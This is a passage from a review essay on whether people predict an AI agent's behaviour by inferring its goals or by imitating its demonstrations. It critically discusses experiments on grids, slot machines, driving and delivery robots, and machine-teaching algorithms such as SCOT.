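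Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues' slides for a 2019 talk, *Toward Robust Summarization of Agent Policies*, suggest improving the models with better measures of similarity for imitation and "sparsity assumptions" for goal inference. A sparse reward function depends on only a few features, and "get to blue" depends on one. Anyone who looked only for the shortest way to blue would have made mistakes wherever the agent detoured around a heavily penalised colour, which could explain some of the gap between people's 66% and the algorithm's 100%.

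### Too many differences between the tasks

The clinical task and the grid differed in so many ways that the experiment can't show why people used different methods.

| | Grid | Clinical task |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Complete map with arrows | Separate bar graphs |
| States in the summary | 24 | 12 |
| Effect of an action | Obvious from the map | Unknown, or visible only in short sequences |
| What the agent seems to want | To stop on blue | Hard to tell from disguised blood values |
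| Familiarity | Like many simple games | Unfamiliar to most people |

In the clinical task, goal inference may have been impossible for most participants. One was unsure whether the bars stood for something good or bad. Lage and colleagues make the same point in their talk, where they write the reward in Pac-Man as a sum of pellets and ghosts, and the reward in the HIV simulator as three question marks. Participants with the imitation-based summary saw only isolated cases, so they couldn't observe what happened to a patient's blood values after a treatment. The one person whose answer counted as goal inference had seen the sequences and used them to work out which bars Treatment A was supposed to lower.

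People may have imitated in the clinical task because they had no other information to use, so it would be misleading to say they preferred imitation. They might have inferred a goal if somebody had told them what the drugs do. This agrees with what Lage and colleagues had expected of the drugs' complicated effects. Afterwards they suggested that familiarity with the task might matter too. The experiment can't separate these two explanations from each other or from the effect of the display.

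They defend the difference in display as a feature of the tasks, since it isn't obvious how to draw a map of every possible patient. That's true, but they could have removed the difference by cutting up the grid instead. Suppose Ruth had seen tile 1 of the eight-tile grid on one card, as a yellow square with an arrow pointing right, and tile 2 on another, as a grey square with an arrow pointing down. She couldn't have seen that both moves bring the agent closer to blue, and she would probably have compared colours like Omar. If most people imitated when they saw such cards, the map would explain the grid results better than familiarity with games.

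An experiment could also make the opposite change, keeping the bar graphs but telling half of the participants which blood values the program is trying to lower and how each drug affects them. If these participants stopped matching graphs and began to reason about treatments, the 78% would mainly be due to the others' lack of this information, and a doctor might behave more like the participants on the grid. Lage and colleagues left the question of when people use each method to future research. Ibs, Schäfer and Rothkopf studied the same two strategies in *Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference from Demonstrations* (2024).

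## What decides whether people infer goals or imitate

Other experiments have separately varied some of the conditions that differed between the clinical task and the coloured grid. Most study how people learn to act by watching others, and some let participants believe they were watching a person.

Lage and colleagues thought that whether people infer goals or imitate might depend on how familiar they are with the task or how complex the effects of the actions are. Ibs and colleagues suspect that people imitate when the reward function has many features whose values are hard to work out from the demonstrations, and infer goals when they have seen too few similar states to copy. In their cooking analogy, anyone can make tomato soup by copying each step of a family recipe, but adapting to different ingredients requires some idea of what the steps are for. So a change in the surroundings could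 also matter.

| Possible cause | Effect on goal inference | Effect on imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domain | Easier, because people know what actions do and which outcomes are desirable | Slightly easier, because they know which features to compare |
| Reward function hard to infer | Less reliable | None |
| Many features | More values to work out | Fewer close matches |
| Demonstrations similar to the test states | Little | More accurate |
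| Test in a changed world | Little, if people can plan again | Less accurate where old moves no longer make sense |

Adding features makes both methods harder, and it isn't obvious which is affected more. Suppose Omar compares a tile and its four neighbours with those he has seen. With three colours there are 3⁵ = 243 possible arrangements, and with eight there are 32,768, so on a small grid he will hardly ever find an exact match. Ruth has to learn eight values instead of three, which is harder but perhaps still manageable.

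### Steering a robot on a foreign planet

Ibs and colleagues asked 17 people to steer a robot across a 7 × 5 grid to collect a sample. Crossing a cell used fuel, and the amount depended on the cell's appearance. Ordinary grey cells deducted 1 point and the others deducted between 1 and 20. Cells of one kind were the target, and reaching one earned 100 points. Participants didn't know which kind was the target or how much fuel each kind used, but they saw five demonstrations, each an optimal route from a different starting point to a target cell.

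In each of the 32 trials, participants steered the robot in the original world, which had the same layout as the demonstrations, and in a transfer world with a different layout, where cells that looked the same still deducted the same number of points. The trials differed in the number of features (kinds of cell), the number of cells that were not grey, and the number of kinds that deducted only 1 point.

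The researchers chose the demonstrations with the 2019 study's two procedures, one for goal inference and one for imitation, and modeled the participants with the same two algorithms. They also measured how informative each set of demonstrations was for each method. For goal inference, they calculated how many of the full policy's conditions on the rewards also followed from the demonstrations. For imitation, they counted how often the algorithm was wrong about the remaining states of the original world.

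Participants made fewer suboptimal moves than the imitation algorithm in both worlds. Like the goal-inference algorithm, they did about equally well in each. The goal-inference algorithm also generally gave participants' routes a higher probability than the imitation algorithm did. Imitation better explained only 19 of 224 transfer routes (8%), and 16 of those 19 came from trials with more than seven features.

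This challenges the earlier result on the coloured grid, where about a quarter of participants clearly described goal inference and most did little better than guessing. People can evidently do much better on a grid, in a way that resembles goal inference. However, the instructions or the display could explain the disagreement. Ibs and colleagues told participants that crossing cells used fuel and asked for the most economical route, so participants had to think about fuel use, whereas Lage and colleagues had asked only what the agent would do next. Everyone in the newer study also saw complete routes that ended at the target, while nearly half of the earlier participants saw separate arrows.

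Ibs and colleagues offer another explanation, that imitation gave participants no advantage in the transfer world because it works less well when the layout changes. This doesn't fit their results, in which the imitation algorithm made more suboptimal moves in the original world than in the transfer world. Participants' routes also resembled goal inference in the original world, where the layout hadn't changed. They may have been preparing for the change, because every trial included one.

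Of the 19 routes, 16 had more than seven features, but this is weak evidence that people switch to imitation when there is more to work out, because the paper doesn't report what proportion of all 224 routes came from such trials. If half did, 16 or more of the 19 would come from them by chance only about 0.2% of the time, compared with about 26% if three-quarters did. The paper also doesn't explain why it reports 224 transfer routes, when 17 people completing 32 trials each would produce 544.

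The comparison may also have been unfair to imitation. The researchers converted the imitation algorithm's scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(score). If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and nobody rescales them, an action that scores 1 while the other three score 0 gets a probability of only e / (e + 3) ≈ 48%. If both algorithms correctly predict all five moves of a route, but goal inference gives each move a probability of 90% and imitation gives each 48%, the route is about 24 times as probable under goal inference. The researchers don't say whether they rescaled the scores, so the bias may be smaller than this or absent.

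It is still unclear why people imitated in the clinical task. The robot's moves had obvious effects, and participants knew the goal was to find a target and save fuel, but the effects and purpose of the drugs were obscure. The 16 routes would fit the idea that people imitate when a task gets complicated, but they can't show whether unfamiliarity or the hidden effects of the drugs mattered more. Ibs and colleagues call this a first study and plan trials that cover the different levels of information more evenly.

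### Making the goal harder to infer

Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, directly varied how difficult it was to infer a goal. In psychology, "emulation" means working out someone's goal and then pursuing it in one's own way. Participants watched a video of a partner choosing between slot machines that gave out green, blue and red tokens. Only one colour was valuable at any time, and participants had to work out which from the choices of the partner, who knew. On a third of the trials, participants chose a machine themselves.

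The machines displayed their probabilities, and one of the three was always out of use. Suppose they look like this:

| Machine | Green | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 75% |

The partner takes A when the alternative is C, so the valuable colour is green or blue. The partner then takes C when the alternative is B, so the colour is green or red, and must therefore be green. If the next choice is between A and C, Ruth takes A and has a 75% chance of a green token. Omar copies the partner's latest choice, so he takes C and has a 20% chance.

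In the harder blocks of trials, the probabilities were 50%, 30% and 20%. Ruth can reason in the same way, but the differences between the machines are smaller. The researchers also made the valuable colour change once in a stable block of 30 trials and five times in a volatile one. Frequent changes made the partner's actions less consistent and so less useful to imitate.

Thirty people took part, and another 30 took part in a preregistered replication. The table shows the average probability that a model of pure goal inference gave to their choices, minus the average probability that a model of pure imitation gave to them. A negative figure means that imitation predicted the choices better.

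| Block | First group | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Clear differences, stable | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Clear differences, volatile | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Small differences, stable | −0.053 | −0.045 |
| Small differences, volatile | 0.007 | 0.009 |

When the goal was easy to infer, people mostly inferred it, whether or not the partner was consistent. When it was hard to infer, they imitated a consistent partner, but if the partner was inconsistent, neither the imitation model nor the goal-inference model predicted their choices significantly better. A model that mixed the two methods according to their current reliability correctly predicted 76.5% of choices in the first group and 74.9% in the second, compared with about 71% for imitation alone and about 68% for goal inference alone. People apparently used both methods within one task.

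This is the best evidence that difficulty matters, but the harder blocks also made goal inference less worthwhile. In the example, taking A instead of C raises Ruth's chance of a green token by 55 percentage points when the differences are clear and by only 20 when they are small. Participants may have imitated because inferring the goal was hard or because it gained them little.

Some of the brain signals that Charpentier and colleagues had linked to imitation in the first group did not appear in the replication. They therefore tried a simpler model, in which an imitator repeats the partner's latest available choice, and whether people imitate or infer goals depends only on how reliable goal inference is. It predicted choices at least as well as the original model in both groups. If the simpler model is right, making demonstrations easier to copy won't make people imitate more, as long as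 the goal remains equally clear. The researchers devised this model after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new data.

The participants also knew that the partner was fully informed and chose optimally. People watching an AI agent often don't know whether it is fully informed or chooses optimally, so they may consider goal inference less reliable.

### Inferring when copying would do

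In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017), participants watched two players whose food preferences they already knew and had to work out what the slot machines gave. Each machine dispensed three foods with different hidden probabilities. One player had similar tastes to the participant and the other had dissimilar tastes, and both could see their winnings. Participants saw 100 choices by each player but never the food, and made 50 choices themselves.

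These participants used the player's known goal to infer how the machines worked, whereas Ruth uses her knowledge of the grid to infer the agent's goal. Similarly, if the doctor from the clinical example knew that the program's goal was to lower a certain blood value, she could infer from its prescriptions which drugs it predicts will do that.

A model that inferred the machines' contents predicted the choices of almost all 43 participants better than an imitation model, which learned how often the player chose each machine. The inference model did better even though the researchers let the imitation model reverse its preferences when the player had dissimilar tastes. It also did better when the player had similar tastes and participants could simply have copied. People therefore sometimes infer more than they need to, although each participant also had a session in which copying would have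 failed.

The models differed most in their predictions for the middle-ranked machine when the player's tastes were unlike the observer's. An imitator can copy or reverse the player's preferences, and either way the middle machine stays in the middle. An observer who knows what the machines contain can apply her own tastes, and she may like her second choice of food almost as much as her first, or hardly at all. In their reply to the journal's reviewers, Collette and colleagues explain that their inference model had three adjustable numbers that could capture such tastes. Some of its success may come from this flexibility, though the comparison penalised models for having more adjustable numbers. They also argue that an observer who knows the contents could choose well if new machines appeared, but they didn't test this.

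### More to remember

*Playing to win or playing to learn?* (Witt, Vasama and colleagues, 2023) used a card game to vary the number of separate values a person has to learn, which resembles the number of features. In each round, 71 participants learned the ranking of six, nine or 12 cards from a demonstrator who knew it. After each of the demonstrator's choices, participants tried to pick the best of three cards. These always included the card the demonstrator had chosen, which was not always the best.

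When there were more cards, participants did not copy the demonstrator more often overall, but they did copy more often when another card was better than the demonstrator's. We would expect this if they resorted to imitation when they had more to keep track of. They picked the best card 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Copying the demonstrator every time would have done slightly better, so participants who tried something more demanding gained nothing from it on average.

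The ranking also reversed once in every round, and participants knew this would happen but not when. After the reversal, on trials where copying was not the best choice, they were about as accurate as a model that inferred whether the ranking had flipped, and more accurate than a model that had to relearn the values card by card. But Witt and colleagues compared only average accuracy and did not fit the models to individual choices. They note that they could make any of the models perform worse by giving it fewer hypotheses. A less capable version of the first model could therefore produce the same average as a mixture of methods. Witt and colleagues describe the demonstrator only as omniscient, so we can't tell whether participants thought of it as a person or a program.

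### Changed worlds and the cost of inference

A goal is more useful to an observer than a list of moves if the surroundings are going to change. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025) reports this effect in written advice. In its experiment, 1,093 people played a fishing game in chains of six "generations", leaving messages for their successors. In the chains where each bait kept catching the same fish, 95.5% of the final messages mentioned a bait and 23.6% mentioned a fish, which was the goal. In the chains where the baits changed between generations, 78.7% mentioned a fish.

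However, players didn't know that the baits would change, and the researchers passed on the messages of successful players more often. Advice about goals may therefore have spread because it worked, even if nobody decided that goals were more useful. Players also didn't watch each other, so the experiment is weak evidence of what an observer of an AI agent would do.

Learners can sometimes perform well in a changed environment without inferring goals. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated learners in a 10 × 10 maze with four possible reward sites. The learners could observe an expert for ten runs. Some tended to move towards the expert and others gave extra value to the actions they saw it take, but none inferred its goals. The expert then disappeared, and in two of the three experiments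 the researchers also swapped two rewards or moved the starting points.

Learners that followed the expert without learning a map did very badly once the expert was gone. Those that also learned a map could plan new routes and recovered well from the changes. In effect, the expert had led them to useful parts of the maze, where they learned from their own experience.

These simulations involved no people, so they don't show how people learn. They do suggest caution with transfer tests in which participants explore the world and collect rewards themselves, since an imitator could gradually learn what a goal inferrer works out in advance. A transfer test remains informative for participants who only watch, because they have no such experience. Keßler and colleagues describe reasoning about other minds as computationally demanding, but they included no goal-inferring learner, so their results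 don't show how much effort imitation would save.

### Whom people think they are watching

The players in Collette and colleagues' experiment were a computer program, but participants saw videos of men called Franky and Andrew, and all said afterwards that they had believed the players were real. The experiment therefore shows that people can make sense of an artificial agent's choices by reasoning about preferences, but not that they would do so if they knew it was artificial. Charpentier and colleagues also showed participants a video of a partner pressing a button. Of the experiments described here that compared imitation with goal inference, only Ibs and colleagues' experiment and the 2019 study presented participants with a robot or an artificial agent.

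This difference could also affect imitation. Children copy events less reliably when no actor is visible, according to research cited in *Neural responses when learning spatial and object sequencing tasks via imitation*. If the same is true of adults, they may be less inclined to imitate arrows on a grid than a hand pressing a button. None of these experiments attributed the same moves to a person for one group and to a program for another, so we don't know how large the effect would be.

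### Watching an agent that is still learning

So far the agents' policies have mostly been fixed or close to optimal. Inferring goals and imitating are both harder when the agent is still learning, because its early actions demonstrate a policy that will soon change.

Suppose Ruth is watching an agent on the eight-tile grid and considers blue and red equally likely goals. On an early run, the agent goes right from tile 3. If its goal were blue, this would waste two moves and lose 4 points, since each move subtracts 2. If Ruth assumes the agent is competent, with β = 0.5 as before, the move is e^(0.5 × 4) ≈ 7.4 times as probable if the goal is red as if it is blue, so her probability for red rises to 88%. On a later run, the agent goes left from the same tile, which is equally strong evidence for blue and returns her to 50%. If she had dismissed the first move as a beginner's mistake, she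 would now give blue 88%. Omar has also seen the agent go both right and left from tile 3, and he has to decide whether to give the later move more weight.

For *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) first interviewed nine people who watched a reinforcement-learning agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes in the ice. The participants knew the agent was artificial. Of their 264 separate statements, 50 were about how the agent made decisions, 36 about what it knew, 23 about its goals and 18 about how it learned. One person thought it was trying to avoid the ice, and another described something more like a routine: "1 down, one right, then 2 down one right, then three down".

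In a larger study, 34 people watched a robot learn to clean a room and another learn to push a box of medicine across a table. They saw three videos of each, from early, middle and late in its training, and wrote down what they thought its goals and knowledge were, how it made decisions and how it learned. Remarks that the robot lacked knowledge almost disappeared by the last video. This suggests that people allow for inexperience, unlike an observer with a constant β.

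These observers also credited the agents with goals they didn't have. Some interviewees thought the agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, though its reward function didn't include safety. An agent may take a safe route only because falling into a hole ends the run without a reward, and an observer who thinks it values safety for its own sake could wrongly predict its behavior in other environments.

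The study bears directly on artificial agents, but it can't show whether people prefer to infer goals or imitate. The interviewer asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", which invites answers about minds. In the larger study, participants read about the robot's objectives and rewards before watching it, then answered a separate question about its goals. Hilpert and colleagues never asked anyone to predict the robot's next action. Someone who writes that the robot wants to clean efficiently may still predict its moves by remembering where it went last time.

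### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out why people switch between inferring goals and imitating, an experimenter could start with one grid and one agent and change one condition for each group.

| Cause to test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Half of the participants practise with the controls first, which are letters instead of arrows | Map, rewards and demonstrations |
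| Difficulty of inferring the reward | Either one colour matters or every colour has its own cost | Number of colours and the agent's actions in the test states |
| Number of features | Some tiles also have stripes or dots that don't affect the agent | Reward function |
| Coverage of the test states | Some demonstrations closely resemble the test states | What the demonstrations reveal about the rewards |
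| Changed world | Half of the participants learn beforehand that a second test will use a new layout | Demonstrations and the first test, on the original layout |

Participants should predict the agent's moves rather than steer it, because asking for the best route already suggests thinking about what to avoid. The test should use states like tile 7, where goal inference predicts left and imitation predicts right. Answers of up or down then show how much people are guessing. Suppose a group answers left 50% of the time, right 30%, and up or down 20%. Guessers choose up or down half of the time, so guessing accounts for about 40% of the answers, including ten percentage points each of left and right. That leaves 40% for goal inference and 20% for imitation. If the group that saw extra stripes and dots gave fewer goal-based answers and more imitative ones, the number of features would be the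 reason. If it only answered up or down more often, the extra features would have confused people without changing their method.

Such an experiment would need many more participants than most of those described here. If the share of goal-based answers varies from person to person about as much as accuracy probably did on the 2019 grid (a standard deviation of 24 percentage points), 23 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between two groups. Detecting a 10-point difference would require about 90 per group, or 540 people for a baseline group and one group for each of the five causes.

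Changing one condition at a time would miss causes that matter only in combination. In Charpentier and colleagues' experiment, the partner's consistency clearly mattered only when the goal was hard to infer. A follow-up should therefore combine good and poor coverage of the test states with easy and difficult reward functions. Each of the four groups could also see identical moves attributed to either a person or a program, to test how far the slot-machine results apply to AI agents.

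## Whether demonstrations chosen for a model of the learner teach better

In the clinical task, most people described using imitation, and people predicted the program's treatments better from the summary made for that method. Machine teaching is meant to produce results like this. The teacher starts with a rule, assumes that the learner draws conclusions in a certain way, and looks for the examples from which such a learner would best recover the rule. Here the rule is the agent's policy and the examples are demonstrations. Most researchers who have tried this on people assumed that people infer goals, so they chose demonstrations that convey a reward function.

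### The fewest demonstrations that an ideal learner needs

Brown and Niekum define the problem for a learner who uses inverse reinforcement learning. The teacher looks for the smallest set of demonstrations, D, for which

Loss(w\*, ŵ) = w\* · (μ(π\*) − μ(π̂)) ≤ ε

Here w\* lists the agent's true reward weights, and ŵ lists the weights the learner infers from D. The policies π\* and π̂ are optimal under w\* and ŵ respectively, and μ gives each policy's expected feature totals. The loss is the reward the learner would miss by following her reconstructed policy, scored with the agent's weights, and ε is the largest loss the teacher accepts.

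The learner doesn't need to find the true weights, and no set of demonstrations could guarantee that they would. For example, the delivery robot's penalty for mud equals three steps. If the robot never has to decide about more than one patch at a time, a learner who estimates the penalty at 2.5 steps picks the same routes as the robot and loses nothing. A learner who estimates it at one step drives through mud to save two steps, and loses 3 − 2 = 1 each time.

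For a loss of zero, the demonstrations should establish every condition that the whole policy places on the weights, which together define its behavioural equivalence class. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), which Lage and colleagues adapted for their goal-based summaries, looks for a small set that does this:

1. Work out the agent's best policy and the feature totals to expect after each action in each state.
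2. Compare the agent's action in every state with the alternatives. Each comparison gives a condition on the weights.
3. Delete the conditions that follow from others.
4. Generate the agent's trajectories from every possible starting state, and list the conditions that each one establishes.
5. Pick the trajectory that establishes the most conditions still missing, and repeat until none is missing.

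For the robot, with m again standing for the mud penalty in steps, the candidates might look like this:

| Demonstration | What it establishes about m |
|---|---|
| No mud near the route | Nothing |
| Goes two extra steps around a patch | At least 2 |
| Crosses a patch to save four steps | At most 4 |
| Crosses a patch to save six steps | At most 6, which adds nothing to "at most 4" |
| Long route that goes two extra steps around one patch and later crosses another to save four | At least 2 and at most 4 |

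SCOT picks only the long route. That demonstration is enough for an ideal learner, but Ruth would have to notice two separate trade-offs in a single trip.

Because SCOT always takes the trajectory that establishes the most new conditions, it can pick more trajectories than necessary. Suppose there are six conditions, a to f. One trajectory establishes a, b, c and d, a second establishes a, b and e, and a third establishes c, d and f. SCOT starts with the first and then needs both of the others, although the second and third would have been enough. Still, for any fixed number of demonstrations, greedy selection establishes at least 1 − 1/e ≈ 63% as many conditions as the best selection would.

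An older method, by Cakmak and Lopes, keeps adding the demonstration that removes the most volume from the space of possible weights. It can stop too early because it treats zero volume as complete certainty. If the demonstrations show two equally good actions in the same state, they fix one trade-off exactly, and the possible weights then lie on a slice with no volume, even if the learner still knows nothing about, for example, the value of charging stations. Brown and Niekum compared this method with SCOT on 20 random grids with eight features. At its most thorough setting, the older method took almost three hours per grid and chose 8.5 state–action pairs on average, and an artificial learner given those pairs got 18.6% of the actions wrong. SCOT took about a second and chose 17.2 pairs on average, and the learner got 0.7% wrong.

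A single grid may not contain the situations that would reveal a trade-off, even if the teacher chooses well among its tiles. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) extends SCOT by first selecting environments that reveal complementary conditions, then choosing what to show in each. Its learner, like Brown and Niekum's, is an algorithm. People may overlook a condition that a demonstration logically establishes, so these results don't show that SCOT teaches people well.

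### Learners who cannot tell the best route from a good one

Huang and colleagues expected people to be less exact. Suppose a self-driving car merges behind another vehicle and leaves a gap of 12 metres. With one candidate set of reward weights, A, it would also have merged behind, but with a gap of 11 metres. With another, B, it would have sped up and merged in front. An exact learner rules out both candidates because neither would have produced the exact route she saw. A passenger would hardly notice the one-metre difference, and so might rule out only B.

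The researchers therefore replaced exact elimination with a distance between the route that the learner saw and the route that a candidate would have produced. They measured this distance in three ways:

- by reward, as the points that the observed route loses compared with the candidate's best route, under the candidate's own scoring;
- by position, as the average physical distance between the two routes;
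- by strategy, so that all routes that merge behind count as identical, and all that merge in front count as completely different from them.

A learner can keep every candidate whose distance is within some limit τ and drop the rest. Or she can multiply each candidate's weight by exp(−λ × distance), so that the weight shrinks as the distance grows. If the average distance is 1 metre for candidate A and 15 metres for B, any limit between the two keeps A and drops B, while the second method keeps both but multiplies A's weight by exp(−λ) and B's by exp(−15λ).

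| Learner model | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Position, cut-off at 2 metres | Kept | Ruled out |
| Position, gradual, λ = 1 per metre | Weight × 0.37 | Weight × 0.0000003 |
| Strategy | Kept | Ruled out |

Combining three distances with two ways of using them, a cut-off and a gradual version, gives five models rather than six, because the two versions are the same for the strategy distance. The gradual version with reward as the distance is maximum-entropy IRL.

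For each model, an algorithm chose up to ten demonstrations one at a time, always adding the driving situation that most increased the modelled learner's belief in the true weights. It chose more than one for the approximate learners but only one for the exact learner, because any other candidate weights would have produced at least slightly different driving in that situation.

### The driving experiment

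The simulator had a three-lane road with the self-driving car and one other vehicle. The researchers created 21,216 situations by varying the other vehicle's lane, distance and speed, and whether the self-driving car had to go straight or move into the right lane. In most, the self-driving car could reach its goal without reacting to the other vehicle. The rest fell into three classes, each with two opposite strategies.

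| Situation | One strategy | The other strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Merging into an occupied lane | Speed up and merge in front | Slow down and merge behind |
| Slower vehicle ahead | Stay behind it | Change lanes to pass |
| Vehicle close behind | Speed up | Change lanes |

The reward function penalised the car for being close to the other vehicle, accelerating, departing from the initial speed, turning and being far from the goal. The researchers set the weights so that the car was not overly cautious.

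They recruited 191 people online and randomly assigned each one to see the examples chosen for one of the six learner models. At the end they asked what the car's two possible goals had been and removed the 30 people who answered wrongly, leaving 161. Each participant took six tests, one for each strategy in the table. Each test showed four routes, two for each strategy, and the participant chose the one that best matched the car's driving style. Someone guessing at random would be right 25% of the time, and someone who knew only which strategy to expect would be right 50% of the time.

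Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and this rating was scored as positive if they had chosen correctly and negative if they had not. Someone who always guesses would average −3.5 with a confidence of 7, but −0.5 with a confidence of 1. A set of examples could therefore score well by making people less sure of their mistakes.

The best approximate model measured distance by position and used a cut-off. Its examples led to significantly better scores than the single example chosen for exact inference (p = 0.025). But the researchers chose this model because it did best out of five in the same data. If all six sets of examples had been equally good, the best of five would still have beaten the sixth by this much in about one experiment in 20. Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference. The number of examples could have explained the result,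 but it had almost no correlation with performance across the groups (r = 0.03).

Huang and colleagues also tested whether chosen examples teach better than random examples of the car's driving. They recruited another 33 people, of whom they kept 28, and showed them eight random situations. To avoid an unusually lucky or unlucky selection, they generated 1,000 random sequences and used the one with median informativeness for an exact learner. People shown the best approximate model's examples scored higher than those shown random ones, but not significantly (p = 0.23). The examples chosen for exact inference seemed to do worse than random ones, so choosing examples with the wrong model of the learner may be worse than using no model.

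### Seeing only one of two opposite strategies

In individual tests, participants did well on a strategy if they had seen an example of it. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For instance, after watching the car merge in front of another vehicle, they tended to think it would always merge in front.

This would be odd for a learner who reasons only about which weights fit. An example of merging in front shows her something about how the car trades safety against speed, which should help her, or at least not hurt her, when she considers a situation where merging behind is better. Omar's method easily explains the mistake. If the only merge he remembers was in front, he expects another one in front. If he remembered no merge, he would have to guess, and would sometimes be right.

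Ruth could also make this mistake if she thinks that somebody chose the examples to teach her. A helpful teacher who shows only merges in front would presumably have included an exception if there were one. Brown and Niekum built an artificial learner that reasons this way. It favours reward functions under which the demonstrations are both optimal and close to the best possible lesson. In a ball-sorting task, it learned more efficiently from SCOT's demonstrations than a learner that ignored the teacher's intentions. The driving experiment can't show whether participants imitated the demonstrations or trusted the teacher too much, but the remedy in either case is to show both strategies.

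Huang and colleagues tested this remedy on another 63 people and kept the data from 53. One group saw the examples chosen using the best approximate model, plus extra examples so that every strategy appeared. The other group saw one random example of each strategy, including the two ways of driving in the uneventful situations.

| Comparison with the eight random examples | p |
|---|---|
| Approximate model alone | 0.23 |
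| Random examples that cover every strategy | 0.159 |
| Approximate model, plus coverage of every strategy | 0.049 |

Only the combination was significantly better than random examples, and the result was barely significant. The researchers note that they did not correct this p value for the number of comparisons, and even doubling it would put it above the usual threshold of 0.05. The groups in this follow-up were also recruited separately from the earlier ones, so participants were not assigned to examples purely at random.

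The paper reports the overall effect of coverage as F(1,107) = 1.82, p = .07, but that F corresponds to p ≈ 0.18. The researchers may have printed a t value by mistake, since a t of 1.82 would give p ≈ 0.07 and be equivalent to an F of 3.3. The effect is not significant in either case.

They conclude that the learner model is useful because coverage with the model was significantly better than random examples, whereas coverage alone was not. This doesn't follow. Judging by the p values, the advantage over random examples was about 2.0 standard errors with the model and 1.4 without it. If the groups were similar in size and spread, the two kinds of coverage differ from each other by only about 0.6 standard errors, which would give a p value of nearly 0.6. An experiment would need around 600 people in each group to detect such a small difference reliably, and these groups had fewer than 30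 on average.

The tests also favoured coverage, because each of the six strategies had exactly one test. A passenger who mostly meets slower vehicles ahead would benefit less from an example of merging. The experiment used one reward function and one set of examples per method, so it can't show whether the methods would do well for a more cautious car.

### Demonstrations that contradict the learner's expectations

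Lee, Admoni and Simmons adapted SCOT more directly to human learners. Their first attempt, *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), used scaffolding, in which lessons start easy and get harder. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 study with the delivery robot, they report that this had not significantly improved learning. They suspected this was because they had compared each demonstration with versions that changed a single action, as standard IRL does, instead of with the whole route a person would have expected.

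Their new method keeps a model of the learner's current beliefs. It samples reward functions that she might still consider possible and works out the route the robot would take under each. It then compares these routes with every available demonstration and shows her the demonstration that would eliminate the largest share of her beliefs. After updating the model, it repeats the process until no demonstration would add anything.

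Suppose Ruth has seen the robot make a two-step detour and now considers every mud penalty between 2 and 10 steps equally likely. If the robot crosses a patch to save eight steps, the penalty is at most 8, which leaves three-quarters of her range. If it crosses a patch to save four steps, the penalty is at most 4, which leaves a quarter. The method shows her the second demonstration, for which three-quarters of the penalties she considered possible would have led her to wrongly predict a detour.

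The same reasoning gives a measure of test difficulty, which is the inverse of the overlap between the learner's beliefs and the reward functions that would produce the correct route. Suppose a beginner thinks every penalty between 0 and 10 steps is equally likely.

| Test | Penalties that give the right answer | Share of beliefs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mud on the shortest route | 0 to 10 | 100% | 1 |
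| A patch with a two-step detour | 2 to 10 | 80% | 1.25 |
| One patch with a two-step detour and one with a four-step detour | 2 to 4 | 20% | 5 |

By this logic, the most informative demonstration is the one the learner would find hardest to predict. A perfect reasoner benefits from the surprise, but a person may not be able to work out why her prediction was wrong.

The researchers recruited 216 people and removed four who performed exceptionally poorly on the tests. Each participant learned about a robot in three domains. In the first, the robot delivered parcels across mud; in the second, it crossed two kinds of penalised tiles; and in the third, it could pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each move. Participants watched five demonstrations in each of the first two domains and seven in the third, then drew the robot's best route in six new situations per domain, two at each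 level of difficulty.

Participants got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. They were also less confident on harder tests (a correlation of −0.36). The learner model could therefore predict which tests people would find difficult without information about individual participants, but this doesn't prove that people eliminate reward functions. In an easy test, many different rewards lead to the same route, so a person who has learned nothing can get it right by choosing an efficient route. The paper does not report whether a simpler measure, such as the number of mud patches, would have predicted difficulty as well.

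Participants who saw demonstrations chosen based on their expected beliefs did better on hard tests than those who saw demonstrations chosen by the older method (44% against 37%, p = 0.048), but worse on easy ones (83% against 90%, p = 0.002). Each person took six hard tests, so the gain was less than half a test per person. The choice of demonstrations had no significant effect overall (p = 0.49), and participants found the new ones more mentally demanding. In theory, all the sets conveyed the same amount of information by the end, so an ideal learner would have done equally well with any of them.

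The averages combine two groups in each condition. Half of the participants saw demonstrations that introduced the features gradually, for example mud first, then charging stations, then both together.

| Demonstrations | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Older method, features introduced gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Against expectations | 75% | 42% | 63% |
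| Against expectations, features introduced gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |

The whole loss on easy tests comes from the group that saw surprising demonstrations about several features at once. When the features were introduced gradually, surprising demonstrations did not lower scores on easy tests, and the group that saw them had the highest average on hard tests. But the four groups' overall scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.12), so these results are weak grounds for recommending that combination. In two domains, the researchers also chose the third group's demonstrations slightly differently, selecting ones with 70% of the maximum information gain so that the group would see as many as the others.

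### Adapting the lessons to the learner's answers

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals* suggests that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. A teacher who never asks questions can't notice this. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, therefore tested people during the lessons and used their answers to choose what to show next.

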